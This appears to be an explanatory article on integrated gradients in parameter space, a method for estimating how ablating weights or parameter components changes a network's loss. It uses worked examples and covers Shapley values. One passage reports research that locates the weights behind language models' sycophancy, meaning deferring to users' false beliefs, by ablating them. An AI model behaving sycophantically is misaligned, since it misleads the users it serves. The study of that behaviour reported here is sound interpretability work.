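# Integrated gradients in parameter space for estimating how weight ablations change the loss

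## What does ablating weights do to the loss, and why is one gradient not enough to predict it?

Integrated gradients in parameter space estimates how much worse a neural network performs when some of its internal numbers are set to zero or another reference value. The method adds up the slope of the network's error along the straight line from the original numbers to the altered ones. Researchers often measure the slope only once, at the start of the line, and extrapolate, because this takes much less computation. The longer method exists because that extrapolation can be badly wrong.

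A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixel values, repeatedly multiplies by weights, adds the products and applies simple nonlinear functions, and then outputs a score for each label. Written as a list, the weights form a vector θ. For a network with 67 million weights, θ is a point in a space of 67 million dimensions, called parameter space.

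A forward pass is one run of the network on an input. The loss L(θ) measures how bad the network's outputs are over a set of examples, and training adjusts θ to reduce it, using the gradient to set the direction of each step. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂L/∂w, one per weight w. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A backward pass computes all the slopes at once by working through the network in reverse after a forward pass.

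Call the trained weights θ₀. To ablate some of them is to replace them by a reference value, usually zero, which moves the network from θ₀ to another point θ₀ + Δ. For a single weight w set to zero, the displacement Δ has −w in that weight's place and zeros everywhere else. The loss effect of the ablation is

L(θ₀ + Δ) − L(θ₀),

the loss at the ablated weights minus the loss at the trained ones. It is positive when the ablation does harm. It can also be negative: Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to a small network trained on modular addition in which removing certain parts improves the loss, perhaps because training stopped before it had cleaned them up.

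### Why anyone needs this number many times over

Measuring one loss effect is easy: change the weights, run the network again, subtract. The trouble is that researchers rarely want just one.

The older use is pruning, deleting weights to make a network smaller and faster. The weights to delete are those whose removal changes the loss least, so in principle each weight must be tested separately. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), defined the "saliency" of a weight as this change in the loss and judged it far too laborious to measure weight by weight. Their network, which read handwritten digits, had about 2,600 free parameters.

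Ablation's newer use is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which parts of a network carry out which computation. If removing a part doesn't change the output on some input, the part was not needed for that input. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used ablation to look for the weights behind a language model's habit of deferring to a user's false beliefs. They zeroed 1,000 weights out of billions in each of two models, which weakened the habit and left general abilities largely intact. The models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the two behaviors share mechanisms. Choosing the 1,000 weights required a score for every eligible weight, and testing billions of weights one at a time was not feasible.

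Besides single weights and neurons, we can ablate parameter components, which are vectors that sum to the whole weight vector and may each spread over many layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights this way in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later method based on it to a language model with 67 million parameters. These methods are used to find, for each input separately, which components can be ablated in any combination. With 100 components there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

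The same arithmetic applies to tests that replace a network's activations, the intermediate values of a forward pass, instead of its weights. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron positions for one 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, each of which takes a separate forward pass to test.

### Extrapolating from the trained weights

A Taylor expansion predicts the value of a function some distance away from its slope and curvature here. The first-order Taylor estimate of the loss effect uses the gradient g at θ₀ and nothing else:

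L(θ₀ + Δ) − L(θ₀) ≈ gᵀΔ.

The right-hand side multiplies each weight's slope by that weight's displacement and adds up the products. If only one weight w is set to zero, the sum is −w · ∂L/∂w, the score that Shapira and colleagues computed. One backward pass is enough to compute this score for every weight in the network.

The second-order estimate adds curvature:

L(θ₀ + Δ) − L(θ₀) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

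H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, whose entries measure how the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the formula for one weight as −w · ∂L/∂w + ½w² · ∂²L/∂w². The number of entries in the full table is the square of the number of weights, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for a 67-million-parameter model. Le Cun and colleagues kept only its diagonal, which amounts to assuming that weights do not interact. Finding the curvature along one chosen direction takes much less computation, since an extra backward pass gives the product HΔ without building the table.

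Training adjusts the weights until the loss stops falling. If θ₀ is a minimum, the gradient g is zero there, so the first-order estimate is zero for every ablation, even one that greatly increases the loss. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the gradient term for this reason and ranked weights by the curvature term alone.

Real training often stops short of the minimum. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) argues that early stopping and similar habits leave a gradient worth keeping. This is fair, but the remaining gradient is small, and nothing guarantees that it tracks the damage a large ablation would do. Shapira and colleagues had a better case for using the gradient. Their loss measured the probability a model assigned to its own deferential answers on a purpose-built set of questions, and training had not brought the weights to a minimum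 of that loss. They also used the first-order scores only to choose weights, which can work even when the scores estimate the size of the effect poorly, and they measured all the effects they report after zeroing those weights.

### A loss whose gradient is always zero

Interpretability researchers often care less about whether the ablated network does well than about whether it still does the same thing. Two networks can earn the same average loss with different answers. Bushnaq, Mendel and their co-authors therefore define a behavioral loss, which compares the modified network with the original:

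B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖².

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output on input x with weights θ, the sum runs over the n inputs in the dataset, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The squared distance is convenient, but for language models they suggest a divergence between probability distributions. B is never negative and equals zero at θ₀, so θ₀ is a minimum of B regardless of how well or how long the network was trained.

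The gradient of B at θ₀ is therefore exactly zero. By the chain rule, each input's contribution to the gradient has f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) as a factor, which is zero at θ₀. The contribution is zero for every input, whereas the gradient of an ordinary training loss is zero at a minimum only because the gradients of different examples cancel on average. The first-order estimate thus gives no information about how ablations change the behavioral loss.

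The quadratic estimate still applies. For B it equals (1/n) Σₓ ‖JΔ‖², where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. This is the squared length of the linearly predicted change in the output, averaged over the inputs. It is accurate only to the extent that the outputs respond to the weights over the whole distance Δ as they do close to θ₀.

### How the quadratic estimate fails

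A loss with one parameter is enough to break that assumption. Bushnaq and colleagues use the function c²w² + w⁴, with c small, to illustrate how a valley can look different at different magnifications. Read as a loss effect, with d for the distance moved from the trained weight, it becomes

L(d) = c²d² + d⁴.

At d = 0 the slope is zero and the curvature is 2c², so the first-order estimate is 0 and the quadratic estimate is c²d². The fourth-power term leaves no trace in either. With c = 0.1:

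| Distance moved, d | True loss effect | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00000101 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The estimate is very accurate close to the trained weight, but it is half the true value at d = c and too small by a factor of 101 at d = 1. Computing the curvature at d = 0 more precisely would not help, because the curvature there really is that small.

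*Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a general bound on the error of the quadratic estimate, for a pruning method that removes one direction at a time. If the curvature changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the error is at most ρ/6 times the cube of the distance moved. In the toy loss, the curvature changes at a rate of 24d, which is at most 24 between d = 0 and d = 1, so the bound is 4, while the actual error is 1. Doubling the distance makes the bound eight times larger. Local approximations are poorly suited to ablation because the step has to be as large as whatever the researcher wants to remove.

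Measurements on real networks agree. Le Cun and colleagues compared predicted with actual loss as they deleted more weights, and the two curves matched up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the network, before diverging. They attributed the gap to interactions between weights, which their diagonal approximation ignores, and to terms beyond the quadratic, which matter more once larger weights are deleted. Laurent and colleagues pruned small image classifiers in as many as 140 rounds, recomputing the estimates after each round. Pruning in many small steps raised the loss far less than pruning in a few large ones, and with small steps the first-order estimate did about as well as the quadratic one.

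The quadratic model is still in use. *D²Prune* (2026), a pruning method for large language models, sets the gradient term to zero and discards all terms of third order and higher. This is partly justified because it measures error as the squared change in one layer's output. With the layer's inputs held fixed, that error is exactly quadratic in the layer's weights, unlike the loss of the whole network.

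### Saturation

The loss can also be flat near the trained weights because a component's output is close to the limit of its range. Language models make heavy use of the softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. If an option has share s, the slope of that share with respect to the option's own score is s(1 − s). When s is close to 0 or 1, the slope is close to zero, so a small change in the score barely changes the share, and the softmax is said to be saturated.

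Suppose a softmax chooses between two options, and a weight of 7 acting on an input of 1 puts the first option's score 7 above the second's. Setting the weight to zero makes the scores equal, so the first option's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.5, a drop of 0.499. The slope at the trained weight is about 0.0009, so the first-order estimate of the drop is only 0.006. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate to 0.029, about a seventeenth of the actual drop. Roughly nine tenths of the drop happens as the weight goes from 3 to 0, and this part can barely be predicted from the slope and curvature at 7.

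Kramár and colleagues found this failure in practice when they compared gradient estimates with real interventions on activations in the language model Pythia-12B. Many important components received low scores, especially those feeding the softmax in the attention layers. The experiments did not involve weights, but the same reasoning applies to them. Braun and colleagues list saturation as a likely weakness of the gradient scores in their own weight-based method and name integrated gradients as one possible remedy.

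Checking each component for flat spots would not be a reliable safeguard either. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied one-gradient estimates for activations and traced most of the error to the downstream network's response. The component's own curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of that response. Their second-order correction helped, but a single step overshot for large changes, so they had to split the change into several shorter steps and recompute the derivatives at each one.

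### Following the gradient all the way

Both Laurent's pruning rounds and Zhang and Wang's shorter steps improve the estimate by computing new derivatives along the way. Integrated gradients does this along the whole straight line from the trained weights to the ablated ones. It computes the gradient at many points on the line and adds up the slopes in that direction. In the toy loss, the slope is 0 at the start, 0.51 halfway and 4.02 at the end, so the fourth-power term, which the gradient at d = 0 misses, dominates the sum. With enough points, the total equals the true change in loss, a property called completeness.

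The idea came from economics, as a way to divide the cost of a shared project fairly when that cost depends on all the parties' demands together. The Aumann–Shapley method, from 1974, raises all the demands in proportion from zero to their final levels and charges each party for the cost its own demand adds along the way. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, showed that a family of sharing rules can be written as sums of such path methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, brought the straight-line version to neural networks under the name integrated gradients. They applied it to inputs, following a line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual picture and giving each pixel a share of the network's output. They too were motivated by flat regions. In their example, a function rises from 0 to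 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level, so at an input of 2 the gradient is zero and gives the input no credit for the rise.

Integrated gradients can be applied to weights as well as pixels. The loss is a function of the weights, just as the output is a function of the input, so the same sum works along a line in parameter space. *SInGE* (2022) uses a line from a network's current weights to zero to decide which neurons to prune. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead connects a network that repairs damaged images to one that only reproduces its input, and uses the gradients in between to find the weights responsible for the repair.

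## How does integrating the gradient along a line recover the loss change?

Write θ′ for the ablated weights θ₀ + Δ. The ablation path is the straight line

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ′ − θ₀), with t running from 0 to 1.

The network is intact at t = 0, and the ablation is complete at t = 1. In between, each weight being ablated has shrunk by a fraction t of its trained value, so a weight that started at 2 is 1.4 at t = 0.3. The other weights keep their trained values throughout.

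The attribution of weight i is its displacement times the average slope of the loss with respect to that weight along the line:

Aᵢ = (θ′ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂θᵢ(θ(t)) dt.

The integral equals the average slope along the line because t covers an interval of length 1. Replacing that average with the slope at t = 0 gives the first-order Taylor estimate.

Suppose the ablation sets a positive weight w to zero and the loss rises as w shrinks. The displacement and the slope ∂L/∂w are then both negative, so the attribution is positive. With this sign convention, a positive attribution means that removing the weight as part of this ablation adds to the loss. If the ablation leaves a weight unchanged, its attribution is zero.

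Sign conventions differ between papers. Feng and colleagues multiply the average gradient by the trained weights minus the baseline, so their attributions add up to the trained loss minus the baseline loss, and a useful weight scores below zero. Their code then takes absolute values before adding up the scores within a filter. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also takes absolute values. It fine-tunes a language model by adding an update to the frozen weights, and scores each entry of the update along the line from no update to the full one. Absolute values no longer add up to the loss change. For example, attributions of 3 and −2 add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 5. They also no longer distinguish a weight whose removal would improve the loss from one whose removal would worsen it.

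The definition carries over to parameter components, the vectors into which Braun and colleagues split a network's weights. Removing component P_c subtracts it from the weights, so its displacement is −P_c, and its attribution is

A_c = −P_c · ∫₀¹ ∇L(θ(t)) dt.

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the component is a single weight, P_c has one nonzero entry. The line ends at θ′, the sum of the components that remain after the ablation, which is 0 if the ablation removes all of them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the vector of scores that a softmax turns into attention weights. That vector is also a sum of parts, and each part's attribution is the integral of its inner product with the gradient.

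### Why the attributions add up

The proof of completeness takes only a few lines. Let h(t) = L(θ(t)) be the loss on the path as a function of t alone. Each weight moves at the constant speed θ′ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ, so by the chain rule

h′(t) = Σᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ) × ∂L/∂θᵢ(θ(t)).

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0). The right side is the sum of the attributions, so

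Σᵢ Aᵢ = L(θ′) − L(θ₀),

which is the loss effect. For components, the vectors −P_c of the ablated components add up to Δ, so their attributions have the same total. With the behavioral loss B, which is zero at the trained weights, the total is simply B(θ′).

The average must weight every part of the line equally. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a variant that multiplies the gradient by a chosen function of t to emphasize some parts of the path over others. The attributions then sum to a weighted average of the slope h′(t), which generally differs from the change in the function.

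Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *LCA* that any path between two weight vectors, straight or not, gives the same total, because the integrand is the gradient of a single function. They followed the training path and divided each step's change in loss among the weights. In a typical step, barely more than half of the weights helped to reduce the loss. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, had already integrated along the training path to find the weights a network should protect when it learns a new task. They flipped the sign so that a weight gets positive credit for lowering the loss.

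These two methods use the same mathematics as the ablation path, but their totals compare the trained network with the untrained one it started from, whereas an ablation compares the trained network with one that lacks some of its parts. A weight that was already useful at its random starting value and hardly moved in training therefore gets almost no credit on the training path, even if removing it would ruin the network.

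Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the simplest path, and the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables with equal values alike. They also argued, from Friedman's theorem on cost sharing, that only path methods satisfy a short list of requirements that includes completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that shares are never negative, but a network's output can fall along the path, as can its loss during an ablation. The claim does hold for smooth functions if attributions are also required not to be negative when the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues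 also credit Lerma and Lucas with showing that other single paths meet all the original requirements. The straight line is therefore a sensible convention, but the proof of completeness does not require it.

### Kinks and jumps

The proof assumes that the loss has a slope along the line and that adding up this slope gives the change in loss. Many networks contain ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A ReLU has a kink at zero, so its slope is not well defined there.

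Sundararajan and colleagues state the condition as continuity plus differentiability "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set of zero total size. ReLU networks meet this condition, but taken literally it is slightly too weak to guarantee that integrating the gradient recovers the change. The Cantor function is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0, but it rises from 0 to 1. A bound on how fast the loss can change along the path rules out such cases. ReLU networks have this bound because, for a fixed input, the output is a polynomial in the weights as long as the same neurons stay active, and a finite number of these polynomial pieces join without jumps. A function like this has bounded slopes on a line of finite length, and applying a smooth loss to the output keeps the slopes bounded.

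A loss can be differentiable almost everywhere in parameter space and still have a kink at every point of a particular line, because a line has no volume in a space of many dimensions. Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out by requiring differentiability almost everywhere on the path itself. Usually the path crosses kinks only at isolated points, which add nothing to the integral.

Integrating the gradient gives the correct loss change even when the path runs along a kink. At such points, a backward pass may return a vector that is not a gradient in any classical sense. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) proves that, for a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks, the chain rule still holds with that vector at almost every point of any reasonably smooth curve. *Piecewise smooth functions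 and conservative fields* (Traoré, 2026) extends the result to all continuous functions made of finitely many smooth pieces, however irregular the borders between them. Software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, and *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* (2019) shows that this convention is consistent with the chain rule.

How the total change is divided among the weights can depend on how the function is written. For example, ablating both weights of max(w₁, w₂) along the line from (1, 1) to (0, 0) keeps them equal throughout. If the function is written as w₂ + ReLU(w₁ − w₂), a backward pass returns the gradient (0, 1), and w₂ receives the whole change of −1. Writing it as w₁ + ReLU(w₂ − w₁) assigns the whole change to w₁ instead. Exact ties like this are rare in trained networks.

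Jumps in the loss cause larger errors than kinks. If L is the share of wrong answers, it stays constant until an answer flips, then jumps. Its slope is zero wherever it exists, so the integral is zero no matter how many answers the ablation makes wrong. The same problem arises if the network rounds its weights to a coarse grid during the forward pass. The method therefore needs a continuous loss, such as one based on the probability of the correct answer.

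### An example with two weights

Consider a network with one weight in each of two layers and no nonlinearity. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With an input of 1 and a target output of 1, the squared error is

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

Suppose training ended at (1, 1), where the loss is 0, and the ablation sets both weights to zero. The loss at (0, 0) is (0 − 1)² = 1, so the true loss effect is 1.

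The slopes are ∂L/∂w₁ = 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and ∂L/∂w₂ = 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁. Both are zero at (1, 1), so the first-order estimate is 0.

For the quadratic estimate we need the second derivatives at (1, 1). They are 2w₂² = 2 for the first weight, 2w₁² = 2 for the second, and 4w₁w₂ − 2 = 2 for the mixed term. The displacement is Δ = (−1, −1), so all four entries of the Hessian enter with a positive sign:

½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½(2 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 4.

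This is four times the true effect. Keeping only the diagonal, as Le Cun and colleagues did, gives ½(2 + 2) = 2, which is closer only by coincidence.

For the integral, both weights equal 1 − t on the path. Write s for 1 − t. The slope for each weight is 2(s² − 1)s and the displacement is −1, so the two together contribute 4s(1 − s²) at each point. As t runs from 0 to 1, s runs from 1 to 0, and the total is

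∫₀¹ 4s(1 − s²) ds = [2s² − s⁴]₀¹ = 2 − 1 = 1.

By symmetry, each weight receives half.

| t | Both weights | Loss | Slope along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The slope is zero at both ends of the path, so a researcher who checked the gradient only at the trained and ablated weights would still conclude that the loss doesn't change, even though it rises in between. The quadratic estimate overshoots because the loss curves sharply upward near (1, 1), with a second derivative of 8 along the path, but curves downward from about t = 0.42. The same estimate was far too small for the one-parameter toy loss c²d² + d⁴ and is far too large here, so a researcher can't correct for the error by assuming it always has the same direction.

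### The algorithm

On a computer, a finite sum over m points takes the place of the integral. This version uses the midpoints of m equal segments.

```
Inputs: trained weights θ₀, ablated weights θ′,
        dataset D, step count m

G ← 0                               (one entry per weight)
for k = 1, 2, ..., m:
    t ← (k − 0.5) / m
    θ ← θ₀ + t · (θ′ − θ₀)          interpolate the weights
    ℓ ← average loss on D at θ      forward pass
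    g ← gradient of ℓ at θ          backward pass
    G ← G + g / m                   accumulate the average

for each weight i:
    A[i] ← (θ′[i] − θ₀[i]) · G[i]
for each ablated component c:
    A[c] ← −(inner product of P_c and G)
```

G depends only on the two ends of the line, the data and the step count m, so a researcher who has computed it once can get attributions for any division of Δ into components with one inner product per component. The sum of the attributions will differ slightly from the true loss effect because m is finite.

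Every step should use the same data. Completeness applies to a single loss function, and drawing a new random batch at each step changes that function slightly. Zenke and colleagues had a similar problem when integrating along the training path, where noisy gradients from small batches typically made their importance scores too high.

### The total is the part we could have measured anyway

Running the ablated network once gives the same total as the integral, using only forward passes and with no discretization error. This makes it the better way to measure the loss effect of a single ablation, except in special cases where compute is a concern. If the ablation removes only one weight, the integral assigns the whole effect to that weight and so adds no information.

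The integral also divides the total loss change among the weights or components that move together. The measured total is still a check on the result. If the attributions do not add up to it, the step count is too low or the code has a mistake, possibly in the sign. Agreement does not prove that each attribution is accurate, since errors in different attributions can cancel.

Unlike simpler scores, the attributions are in the units of the loss, keep their signs, and are additive over data. Lan and colleagues stress the first two advantages for their training-path version. When L is an average over examples, each weight's attribution is the average of its attributions on the individual examples, so the same calculation can show which inputs depend on a weight.

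Lan and colleagues also criticize importance measures based on Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, because these scores change under rescalings that leave the network's outputs the same. One such rescaling doubles the incoming weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halves the weights of the next. It does not change attributions on the line to zero, because each doubled weight moves twice as far while the loss's slope with respect to it halves.

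### Moving the inputs instead

The original form of integrated gradients varies the input. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that the function being differentiated can be a loss rather than an output score, with the label and the weights held constant. Input attribution and weight attribution can therefore use the same function of inputs, labels and weights, and differ only in which of these they vary. A further variant, described in the essay *Interpretability*, varies the activations of one layer.

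| | Over inputs | Over activations | Over weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | The pixels or word vectors of one example | The activations of one layer | The weights under ablation |
| What stays fixed | All weights | The later layers | The data and all other weights |
| Typical baseline | A black image | Zero activations | Zero for the ablated weights |
| What receives an attribution | Each input feature | Each activation | Each weight or component |
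| What the attributions sum to | The change in output between baseline and input | The change in output between baseline and actual activations | The loss effect of the ablation |

Feng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to weights instead of inputs because they wanted to decide which filters of an image-repair network to update, and a map of important pixels does not identify those filters.

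Choosing a baseline also causes fewer problems for weights than for pixels. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a known weakness of the black-image baseline. A black pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, so its attribution is zero even if the picture shows a blackbird and the network recognizes it by its color. A weight that is already zero also gets an attribution of zero, but this is correct because ablating it changes nothing. The baseline for weights is the ablation whose effect we want to know, so we don't have to guess what the absence of information looks like, as we do for pixels. This advantage shrinks when the baseline is a second trained network, as it is for Feng and colleagues, because the attributions then depend on how that network was trained.

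### Averaging over inputs and weights together

Payne, Patrick and Fernandez (2024), in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, proposed to vary both. A point in their product space is a pair (x, θ) of an input and a setting of the parameters. They object that earlier scores for neurons, such as conductance, integrate over a path of inputs and then credit the result to a neuron, which leaves the parameter space unexplored. Their own basic score is the average gradient of the network's output over a set of inputs Sₓ and a set of parameter values S_θ:

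score = average of ∇F_θ(x) over x in Sₓ and θ in S_θ.

In their experiments, Sₓ is the training set and S_θ is a ball around the trained parameter, with a radius the user picks. They estimate the average by random sampling, using 32 inputs and 32 parameter values in the main pruning tests. Three companion scores measure the variation in the gradients across the samples instead of their mean.

In two image classifiers, zeroing parameters in order of their average-gradient score reduced performance faster than zeroing them at random, at all three radii tested. Payne and colleagues could also eliminate a network's ability to recognize one class of images by restricting Sₓ to images of that class, while the network's overall F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, stayed at about 0.60.

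But the scores do not add up to a loss effect, because the formula has no displacement factor and averages over a ball around the trained weights, not along a path to the ablated ones. The two-weight example shows this if we replace the output with the loss. If w₁ varies symmetrically around 1 while w₂ stays at 1, the slope is 2(w₁ − 1), which averages to 0 for every radius. If both weights vary within a disc of radius r around (1, 1), each average slope is r²/2, so the score depends on a radius unrelated to the ablation. The true effect is 1 in both cases.

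This proposal would become the method defined above if it used the loss as the function, replaced the ball with the line from θ₀ to θ′, and multiplied by the displacement. The average over inputs can stay, because a loss over a dataset already contains it. Zenke and colleagues in 2017 and Lan and colleagues in 2019 had already divided a change in loss among individual weights when Payne and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first method to explain individual weights through the gradient landscape of parameter space. Both earlier methods use a path and a displacement, so their shares have a known total, unlike the product-space scores.

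## What does a component's share mean, and how does it differ from ablating that component alone?

When an ablation sets many weights to zero together, each weight's attribution is its share of the total loss change. This share can differ greatly from the loss change caused by ablating that weight alone, and can even have the opposite sign.

They come from different paths. A shared path shrinks many components together at the same rate, and a single integral yields an attribution for each. A separate path ablates one component while the rest keep their trained values. By completeness, the integral along the separate path for component P_c is

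L(θ₀ − P_c) − L(θ₀),

which is the loss effect of ablating that component alone. A hundred individual effects take a hundred separate paths, whereas one shared path yields a hundred shares. It is tempting to treat the shares as cheap estimates of the individual effects, but two very small networks show that this doesn't work.

### Two pairs of weights with the same shares

The two-weight network from the previous section multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and each weight's share is 0.5 when both go from 1 to 0. Ablating either weight alone already brings the output to zero and raises the loss by 1, so ablating the other as well doesn't raise it further.

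Now take a network that outputs min(1, w₁ + w₂), again with both weights at 1, a target of 1 and a squared-error loss. The output can't rise above 1, so either weight is enough and the other is a spare. Ablating one of them changes nothing, while ablating both raises the loss to 1. On the shared path both weights equal s = 1 − t, and the loss stays at zero until s falls to 0.5. From there on it is (1 − 2s)², and each weight's share is

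∫₀^½ 2(1 − 2s) ds = 0.5.

| | Serial pair: w₁w₂ | Redundant pair: min(1, w₁ + w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss effect of ablating w₁ alone | 1 | 0 |
| Loss effect of ablating w₂ alone | 1 | 0 |
| Loss effect of ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Share of each weight on the shared path | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each weight's share is 0.5 in both networks, although ablating one weight alone has an effect of 1 in the serial pair and 0 in the redundant pair. No correction factor can therefore convert the shares into individual effects for both networks. Dividing the total differently wouldn't help either, because the individual effects add up to 2 in the serial pair and 0 in the redundant pair, while the shares must add up to 1 in both.

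### Half of each interaction

For a quadratic loss, we can work out exactly how shares and individual effects differ. Suppose the ablation removes several components whose sum is S. The gradient of a quadratic loss changes at a constant rate along a line, so on the ablation path it is g − tHS, where g and H are the gradient and the Hessian at the trained weights. Its average over the path is g − ½HS. Taking the inner product with −P_c gives the attribution

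A_c = −g · P_c + ½ P_cᵀHS.

S contains P_c itself and all the other ablated components P_d, so we can separate them:

A_c = [−g · P_c + ½ P_cᵀHP_c] + ½ Σ_{d≠c} P_cᵀHP_d.

The expression in square brackets is the loss effect of ablating component c alone. Each term P_cᵀHP_d is the interaction between c and d, which is the loss effect of ablating both together minus the sum of their separate effects. A component's share is therefore the effect of ablating it alone plus half of each of its interactions, with the other half assigned to the other component.

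The interaction is −1 in the serial pair and +1 in the redundant pair. Adding half of it to each weight's individual effect gives a share of 1 − ½ = ½ in the serial pair and 0 + ½ = ½ in the redundant pair. Neither loss is quadratic, but the two weights in each pair are interchangeable, so they still split the interaction evenly.

Interactions can also make a component's share negative even though ablating it alone raises the loss. Suppose a network outputs w₁ − w₂, with trained weights 1 and 2. The original output is −1, so the behavioral loss is (w₁ − w₂ + 1)², which starts at 0. Ablating w₁ alone raises it to 1, ablating w₂ alone raises it to 4, and ablating both raises it to 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − (1 + 4) = −4. Each weight receives half of it, so the shares are 1 − 2 = −1 for w₁ and 4 − 2 = 2 for w₂. No ablation can improve a behavioral loss, so the share of w₁ is negative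 only because removing w₁ offsets part of the increase in loss from removing w₂.

Losses of real networks also have higher-order terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, derive that integrated gradients divides a product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents. In their example, one variable has exponent 100 and the other has exponent 1, so they receive 100/101 and 1/101 of the total. In a Taylor expansion around the trained weights, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances two weights have moved, this rule splits a d₁d₂ term evenly and a d₁²d₂ term two to one.

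### The Aumann–Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group of players produces together. The players join one at a time in random order, and each player's share is the average amount by which the total rises when that player joins. For ablation, the components are instead removed one at a time, and a component's Shapley value is the average rise in loss when it is removed, taken over all possible orders. In the serial pair, the first removal raises the loss by 1 and the second by 0. In the redundant pair, the first raises it by 0 and the second by 1. Each weight's Shapley value is therefore 0.5 in both pairs.

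The Aumann–Shapley value extends this rule to players who each contribute an infinitesimal amount. If we cut every component into a thousand equal slices and remove all the slices in random order, roughly the same fraction of every component is gone at any moment, so the network stays close to the straight line from the trained to the ablated weights. As the slices get thinner, the combined Shapley value of a component's slices approaches its attribution under integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes this limit as a random walk on an ever finer grid, which concentrates on the diagonal.

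Sun and Sundararajan also proved that the ordinary Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley value agree for all starting and final values if and only if the function is a sum of products in which no variable is raised to a power above one, plus functions of single variables. A quadratic loss has this form when written as a function of how much of each component remains, so the half-of-each-interaction rule also describes the Shapley value.

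For other losses, the two can differ a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a network outputs min(w₁, w₂), its trained weights are 1 and 3, and the target is 1. On the line to zero, w₂ always stays three times as large as w₁, so the output depends only on w₁, which receives the whole loss effect of 1. The Shapley value is 0.5 for each weight. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective. But the first answer is misleading for someone deciding which weights to delete, because w₂ has a share of zero even though ablating it alone raises the loss by 1.

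The practical argument for the straight line is that it takes less computation than an exact Shapley value, which requires the loss for every subset of components. Even 100 components have far too many subsets to compute the loss for each one.

### Other paths give other shares

The shares depend on the path, but the total loss change does not. In the serial pair, if we shrink w₁ to zero before changing w₂, w₁ receives the whole loss change and w₂ receives none. If we shrink w₂ first, w₂ receives all of it.

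With two weights, suppose two paths from the trained to the ablated weights meet only at their ends. By Green's theorem, a weight's shares on the two paths differ by the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂w₁∂w₂ over the area between them. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) uses Stokes' theorem, which generalizes Green's, to show when different paths give the same shares. If the loss is a sum of functions of single weights, the mixed derivative is zero, so every path gives the same shares, and each share equals the effect of ablating that weight alone.

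Trained networks are full of interactions, so the choice of path needs a justification. Lucius Bushnaq and co-workers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, offer one in the essay *Interpretability*. They list five requirements for an attribution method:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the total change.
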